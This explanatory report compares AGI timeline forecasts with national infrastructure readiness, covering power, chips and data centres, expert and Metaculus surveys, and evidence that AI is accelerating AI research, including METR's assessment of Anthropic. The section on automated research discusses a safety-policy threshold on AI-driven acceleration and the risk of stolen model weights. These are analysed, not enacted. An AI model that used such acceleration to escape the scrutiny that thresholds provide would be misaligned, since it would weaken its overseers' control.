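# AGI timelines and whether national infrastructure will be ready in time

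## The two dates being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called AGI timelines. Other forecasts cover when a country will have the infrastructure to train and run such systems on its own soil, including electricity, data centres, chips and secured facilities. Most of the leading developers and most of the construction are in the United States. If AGI comes before the infrastructure is ready, a country will have to use the technology, regulate it or defend itself against it with whatever infrastructure it has by then. How likely that is depends partly on facts about AI and power grids, and partly on what each forecaster means by "AGI" and "ready".

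### How a model uses chips and electricity

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce them. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. The long computation that produces a model is called a training run.

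Running a finished model is called inference. Each answer requires more calculation on the same kinds of chips used for training, so the need for chips continues for as long as people use the model. Until recently, most progress came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that gains now come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model calculate for longer before it answers, which makes each use more expensive. A country with enough chips to train a model may therefore still have too few to run it.

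"Compute" means both the amount of calculation and the chips that perform it. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its 2025 model Grok 4. A 2024 iPad Pro, which performs 38 trillion operations a second, would take around 400,000 years to do the same number.

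Analysts count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training cluster at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed, that many chips would finish the run's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days. Real clusters run well below full speed, so the actual time is longer.

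Frontier AI needs purpose-built sites to power and cool these chips, which engineers pack close together because they must exchange data constantly. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 of the company's newer Blackwell chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. Racks in ordinary data centres commonly draw a tenth of that. Fans cannot remove so much heat, so operators pipe liquid over the chips and expel the heat through large chillers outside.

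The power of a whole site is measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or the average consumption of Seattle. It would supply fewer than 10,000 of those racks, and fewer still after accounting for cooling. Some published figures give IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, while others give facility power, which also includes cooling and losses. Stargate Abilene, for example, is a site in Texas for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Epoch AI lists its planned capacity as 1.2 GW, its cost as $32 billion, its construction time as around two years, and its computing power as more than 250 times that of the machine that trained GPT-4.

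### What counts as AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. Most of the forecasts relevant here use one of three kinds of standard: replacing workers, passing tests, or automating AI research.

The best-known worker-replacement standard is in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. The charter doesn't define which work counts or how much of it is "most". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of specialists and skilled forecasters, uses a much stricter standard. Under the full definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be on sale, must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90%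 of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and must cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

Test-based standards replace "most work" with a list of things that someone can check. Metaculus, a website that aggregates predictions from the public, has such a list for what it calls the first general AI system. Among other things, the system must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and must be able to assemble a model car when connected to a suitable robot. A question like this eventually resolves, but test results can depend heavily on the set-up. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software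 that preserved its reasoning between moves. The testers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The third kind of standard concerns a single occupation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect it in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a looser target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Forecasters care about this job because AI that does AI research could bring all the other milestones closer. Such AI could also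 exist inside one company while accountants and lawyers work much as before.

The expected date of AGI depends heavily on the standard used. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general" system in November 2030. The weaker standard has an easier set of tests, none of which involves a robot. The gap of more than three years between the two dates is longer than Abilene's construction time. A country that broke ground on a similar site at the end of 2026 would finish it more than a year after the expected date of the weaker milestone and almost two years before that of the stronger one.

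Forecasts also differ in whether they concern a capability or its use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three points: when a system first has an ability, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it begins to have large effects on the economy or national security. They cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap reflects the time that adoption takes, but part is probably due to wording, since Sarma and colleagues note that survey answers are very sensitive to how the question is framed.

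People also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. After Astra's release in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models because they could attempt almost any request, however badly. By the panel's stricter standard, AGI is still to come. Any claim that AGI will arrive before the infrastructure is ready, or already has, therefore needs a definition of AGI.

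### What counts as ready

"National infrastructure" covers four things here, and a country can have some of them without the others.

- Electricity: power stations and the grid connections to bring their output to one place, or generators at the data centre itself.
- Data centres, complete with chips. An empty building with a power line trains nothing.
- Secured facilities, which keep outsiders from copying the weights or tampering with the system. Whoever copies the weights has the model.
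- Public bodies able to test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Without them a government has only the developer's word for what a system can do.

Whether each of these is ready depends on a threshold, and the choice of threshold can settle the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Electricity is the clearest example. Epoch AI compared two loads with the average power that several countries generated in 2024. The first was the 3.3 GW planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site, the largest site Epoch AI knew of. The second was 30 GW, the top of Epoch AI's projected range for all AI data centres in the United States by late 2027.

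| Country | One 3.3 GW site | 30 GW in total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| United States | 0.5% | 5% |
| Japan | 2.5% | 25% |
| France | 5% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 9% | 90% |

Whether Britain can be ready depends on what readiness means. With effort, it could host one site of the largest kind, although delivering 3.3 GW to a single district is hard anywhere. Matching the American build-out would take nearly all the electricity Britain now generates.

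Readiness depends on the threshold for the other parts of infrastructure too. A data centre may be secure against ordinary criminals but easy for a foreign intelligence service to breach. A testing body may be able to examine a model only after its release, too late for its findings to change the decision to release it. For chips, the threshold depends on whether the aim is to train one model or to run it for a whole economy. "Will infrastructure be ready for AGI?" is therefore many questions, one for each pairing of an AGI definition with a threshold, and some of them are easy to answer.

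### How capability can come first

An obvious objection to comparing the two dates is that AI is a computation, so it cannot arrive before the machines it runs on. Wherever the first AGI appears, it will have chips, a building and electricity.

That is true, but it guarantees only that one sufficient data centre will exist somewhere in the world. Readiness thresholds usually require something larger, better guarded or in a particular country, so there are four ways AGI can arrive before they are met.

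AGI may need less compute than planners assumed. Planners extrapolate from past growth when they size future sites. Epoch AI, for example, takes Grok 4's 100,000 H100-equivalents, multiplies by five for each year, and arrives at 2.5 million for the largest training run two years later. If developers reached AGI with better methods on half a million chips, it would come while the bigger sites were still under construction. The shift towards post-training makes this easier to imagine, though post-training and longer reasoning use compute too. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, argues that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would be trained on far less text. Bach means this as a criticism of current AI, so it is weak evidence that such a system is close. Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, and an extrapolated threshold could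 as easily be too high as too low.

A company may also be able to train a model that it cannot run at scale. If, for illustration, each AI worker kept one H100 fully busy, the cluster that trained Grok 4 could run 100,000 of them. That would be an enormous research staff, but less than a thousandth the size of the American workforce. A superhuman AI researcher could exist under those conditions, as could a system that passed every test on Metaculus's list. The panel's AGI might not, because its definition caps the price of running a model, and scarce chips push that price up. For this route, whether capability counts as having come first depends on the definition of AGI.

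For most countries, the model will most likely be built abroad, and distance does little to prevent people from using it. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Japanese firms could therefore use an American AGI without a large data centre in Japan. But Japan would lack control over the system, since the developer or the US government could cut off access, and Japanese officials might have no right to inspect it. Whether that counts as being unready depends on why a country wanted its own infrastructure.

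Finally, a data centre's security may not be ready when its hardware is. Construction can be very fast: xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after being told it would take two years. Security is harder to speed up. Epoch AI notes that thousands of workers from many organisations pass through a gigawatt-scale site, so vetting them all is difficult, and that the cooling equipment is visible from space. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights as well. These forecasters want AI development to slow down, and they give no numerical probability for the theft. Stolen weights would be a serious loss, because the thief could skip the training run and would need only enough chips for inference.

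## When forecasters expect AGI

Nobody has a full list of what building AGI requires, so forecasters ask specialists, pool the estimates of many people, or extend a trend such as the growth of training compute. Their dates differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded.

### The expert panel's dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also polls the general public and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events.

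In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists first gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Then, assuming this happens, they gave the year. Both answers used the panel's strict definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation and caps the price of running the system. The definition compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if AI makes people more productive.

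*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. That figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 puts it back in:

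- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 40% by 2047. An even chance overall requires a conditional probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. For the experts, 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date around 2057. These numbers are approximate because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the panelists' individual products. Panelists who doubt AGI will ever come may also be the ones who give late dates.

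The panelists were also forecasting each other's agreement, which could come some time after the system itself. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with similar wording before. In an earlier wave, it asked what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* originally gave a 23% chance of the rapid scenario on that basis. But someone who expects 23% of colleagues to pick a scenario may think the scenario itself almost certain or almost impossible. The institute corrected the report and the announcement after readers objected. The AGI question doesn't have this flaw, since panelists gave a probability, though it was for the panel's agreement rather than the system's arrival.

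The late AGI date is less reassuring because many experts apparently think AI could change the world as much as farming did before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. In the same wave, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level above it, comparable to the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though this is a rough comparison of averages with medians.

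### Metaculus and the earlier surveys

Metaculus lets anyone enter a range of dates with probabilities attached and change it at any time, then combines the entries. About 1,900 people had contributed to its October 2026 forecast for the first "general" system. The forecast gave a 25% chance that a system would pass the site's tests by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036, with a median of November 2030. The panel's experts reach about 25% for their own definition more than a decade after March 2028.

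80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a comparison by a careers non-profit, argues that the tests are too hard in some ways and too easy in others. A system that could do any office job would still fail if it couldn't control a robot, but a system that couldn't carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea could pass.

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI has moved both earlier and later. In 2020 it was around 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. By early 2025, about 1,500 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), and the median was April 2030. It slipped to June 2033 by late October 2025. 80,000 Hours reported that it was still 2033 in February 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. By October 2026, the median was back in 2030.

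The median forecast moved by only seven months between early 2025 and October 2026, even though the early-2025 forecast gave a 25% chance that a system would pass by October 2026 and none did. If forecasters had learned only that, they would have removed the first quarter of their distribution and scaled up the rest. The new median would have been the old 62.5% point (the lost 25% plus half of the remaining 75%). The early-2025 forecast put 50% at April 2030 and 75% at April 2038, so the 62.5% point was around 2034. The actual median is more than three years earlier. Other news must have made forecasters expect AGI sooner, unless the several hundred people who joined in the meantime expected it sooner than the earlier forecasters.

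Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, thousands of published researchers forecast when machines could do every task better or more cheaply than people, assuming science continues without disruption. Their median forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. 80,000 Hours points out that the same researchers gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to outdo the best people in that job in 2027.

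The next table lists these groups' forecasts, with the panel's figures converted as above. The rows for 2022, 2025 and the Samotsvety group, a team of superforecasters with a particular interest in AI, come from 80,000 Hours.

| Forecasters | Standard | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | Metaculus tests | 2048 | not given |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Metaculus tests | about 2029 | not given |
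| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better or more cheaply | early 2030s | 2047 |
| Company leaders, January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 | not given |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Every non-physical occupation, with a price cap | about 2042 | about 2057 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Metaculus tests | March 2028 | November 2030 |

The two superforecaster rows use the same standard for AGI, and the forecasts were made a year apart, but the predicted dates differ by almost 20 years. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members follow AI much more closely than the other group. It's hard to say whether that makes them better informed or just more inclined to take AGI seriously. The same is true of Metaculus, whose AI questions attract people unusually interested in AI.

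### Company leaders and researchers who changed their minds

Leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates and the loosest definitions. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they may also favour early dates because they have shares to sell and staff to recruit. The large sums their companies spend on data centres are some evidence that they believe what they say. Sarma and colleagues warn against counting this spending as independent confirmation, because the firms that spend most are often the ones that give the earliest dates, and a firm might spend only because it fears falling behind.

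Some recent forecasts make stronger claims but are no clearer. Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on whether anyone can score that prediction, objects that it comes with no definition. This matters because Benaich scores his predictions each year. Of the ten from the previous edition, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think even superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities, could arrive in 2027.

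Changes in individual researchers' forecasts are more informative, since each person's definition of AGI stays roughly the same. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about a dozen forecasters from 2023 to April 2026. It compares their dates for when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this standard is a stretch for some of them. From 2023 to early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's date moved from about 2027 to about 2030. In the first four months of 2026, everyone who published a new date moved it earlier.

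The person who compared the forecasts felt able to guess the direction of the next revision, and saw that this was a problem. A consistent forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Anyone who expects that next month they will be more confident in early AGI already has a reason to be more confident today. A run of revisions in one direction can still happen by chance, or because the same few model releases surprised everybody. These forecasters read one another's work and move in overlapping circles, so a dozen similar revisions are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones.

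### Why the dates are decades apart

Forecasts differ partly because definitions of AGI differ. The panel's AGI must be competitive in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the last occupation AI masters, while a superhuman AI researcher has to master only one. Wording also matters, even when the standard seems the same. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" were 69 years apart. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

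Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether current methods are enough. Those who think they are point to scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors shrink by a steady fraction each time its developers double the compute or data. This relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, and people who think scaling will be enough to reach AGI tend to expect it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others think developers also need better designs, and expect AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models lack an internal picture of the world and cannot plan. In October 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. People who think AGI requires replacing deep learning altogether expect it in the 2050s or later.

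Some sceptics make the stronger claim that current models can neither become AGI nor invent the method that would produce it. Events in 2026 have weakened this claim. AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which must have taken some of the originality that sceptics said they lacked. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a new way of building AI may require an expensive training run. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether training runs costing $10 billion or more bring gains on unfamiliar problems, not just on the tests developers already use.

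Forecasters also disagree about what happens once AI can do much of the work of AI research. The last steps to AGI could take months if research then speeds up, or a decade or more if chips run short or good ideas become steadily harder to find.

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AGI would be adopted, which matters mainly when their forecasts are actually predictions of economic change. American factories took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. If adoption is slow, forecasts of AGI by 2030 and of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

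The best-known forecast based on compute, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, starts from the amount of calculation a human brain performs. It estimates how much compute developers would need to train something comparable, then projects when they could afford it. Its median was around 2050, and later analyses with newer data bring it to about 2030. Forecasts of this kind also vary because estimates of the brain's calculation differ by orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than assumed, AGI comes about four years later when compute grows fivefold a year, and 20 years later when it only doubles every two years. A slowdown in data centre construction would therefore mean that the same error delays AGI by much longer.

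### How earlier forecasts have turned out

No one has a track record of predicting AGI, since by most definitions it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions, which found experts' dates indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year it was. The panel's conditional median of 2050 is 24 years away, as was the researchers' date of 2047 when they gave it in 2023. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between the two surveys as a sign of accuracy.

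Near-term forecasts can be checked against results, and recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

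The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

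Todd attributes his errors to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also treated benchmark gains as additive when they are more like multiplication, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%.

The expert panel made a similar mistake in the same survey wave that produced its AGI dates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for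 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 requires about 1.2 doublings in eight months, or one every seven months. That matches the average pace from 2019 to 2025, so the experts had in effect extended the old trend. At that pace, 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would become eight by about September 2027, yet their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Either they expected progress to slow to a quarter of its past pace or less, or they didn't check one answer against the other. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. If the experts assumed the same sharp slowdown in 2027 when they gave their AGI dates, those dates depend on a change that is absent from the panel's near-term forecasts.

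Cotra's scoring of her own predictions is the most useful of these exercises because she attached probabilities and included tasks outside mathematics and programming. In January 2026 she listed ten things that AI might do by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%, so if she was well calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true. She scored them as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). From the easier group, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. From the harder group, she thought it had done mathematics worthy of a top journal, though perhaps it couldn't write the paper well. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't tell whether it could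 yet manage a child's birthday party.

That was already close to what Cotra had predicted for the whole year, with more than four months to go. She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she did not raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes in proportion, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

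How accurate company leaders' forecasts look depends on how they are scored. Todd judges the leaders only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks the most prominent predictions about AI, counts one of five settled predictions as correct, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The website marks a prediction as failed if it misses its deadline, even by a few months, while Todd measures how late it was. Todd's method is more useful for judging whether infrastructure will be ready, because a one-year delay matters much less than a 20-year delay. But the website's sample is tiny and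 selects the boldest predictions, and Todd's six-month rule is weak evidence about promises several years out.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the forecasts about right overall. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters have underestimated progress mostly in recent years and on things that AI companies can measure and train for.

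This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume near-term progress will fall back to its old pace, but it is much weaker evidence about the date of AGI. If, as an illustration, progress toward AGI as the panel defines it were 30% to 50% faster than its experts think, the 24 years to their conditional median would shrink to between 16 and about 18. That would give a date between 2042 and 2044, still more than a decade later than the Metaculus median. The rest of the gap depends on how hard the last tasks are, and as Sarma and colleagues observe, a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it. Benchmarks of mathematics and software are weak evidence about the remaining 20%. They are better evidence about whether AI can take over AI research, which is how most forecasters with early dates expect AI to master the remaining tasks quickly.

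## AI that speeds up AI research

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how far AI had taken over research at leading AI companies. In November, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, estimated how fast progress at Anthropic had become and how much of the increase was due to AI. Within days, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027.

### How the feedback loop works

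To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code, run an experiment on a cluster of chips, study the result and decide what to try next. An AI system that can do some of these steps lets a company run more experiments each month. Some of these experiments lead to better training methods, so the next model arrives sooner. The company can then use that model to do a larger share of the steps.

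Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each new generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needed the same amount of research, the next ones would take six months, then three, then one and a half, and all of them together would take no more than two years. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If each generation needed twice as much research as the one before, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and new generations would still arrive every 12 months.

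A company could truthfully report that AI had made its researchers four times as productive while its models improved only 20% faster. Suppose a researcher spends four days designing, programming and analysing an experiment, and the chips take six days to run it. If an AI assistant makes the researcher four times as fast, the researcher's work takes one day and the whole experiment takes seven days instead of ten, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. Models also improve because developers train them on more chips, and the assistant does nothing to speed that up. If better methods and extra chips each account for half of the improvement, overall progress is (1.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.2 times as fast.

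### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines overall progress. According to a summary of the assessment, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

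The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this scale before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

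Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

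Readers cannot check that guess. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. METR kept control of its conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

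Anthropic's public statements were more modest than METR's, which counts against the suspicion that the company wanted to look impressive. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A doubling due to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company may have had a reason to keep its estimate under two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

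### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation starts with overall progress and works back to the staff:

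- Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to three times. If the two had contributed equally, for instance, the factor would be three, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.
- Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each. With the same chips, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times the labour. She gives a range of four to nine, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
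- Faster research has already used up some of the easier improvements. To keep up the doubled pace, AI must now provide more than it did at the start, perhaps about ten times the original labour.

Ten times the labour here means that each researcher thinks, reads, writes and does everything else ten times as fast. This differs from giving every researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

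Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in informal Slack polls in October, when their average answer was that the company's best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. Her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and staff voted with emoji reactions, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

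Earlier self-reports were not reliable either. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for its staff, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean the equivalent of every employee doing everything four times as fast, and judged it very unlikely. Counting output has problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times its earlier level, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain.

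The estimated speed-up depends as much on the assumption about chips as on how much faster researchers work. Under Cotra's square-root rule, making researchers four times as fast doubles the rate at which methods improve. If methods and compute contribute equally, overall progress is then 1.5 times as fast. In the ten-day experiment above, the same fourfold gain made progress only 1.2 times as fast, because the researcher could do nothing useful while the chips were running. In practice, researchers can use that time to plan better experiments or run smaller ones. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more.

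Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the published index doesn't yet show compounding. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 are consistent with a steeper straight line than before, meaning a faster but constant pace. Cotra's argument that the pace will keep rising depends on AI's contribution to research growing faster than the research gets harder.

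### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, which they called the biggest single influence on it. They estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its old rate. A rough calculation gives the same figure, since progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. But the result depends on the starting estimate. Applying the same 80% to METR's estimate with all developers included, 1.4, gives an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.3.

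The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive. "Research taste" in the table means skill at judging which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
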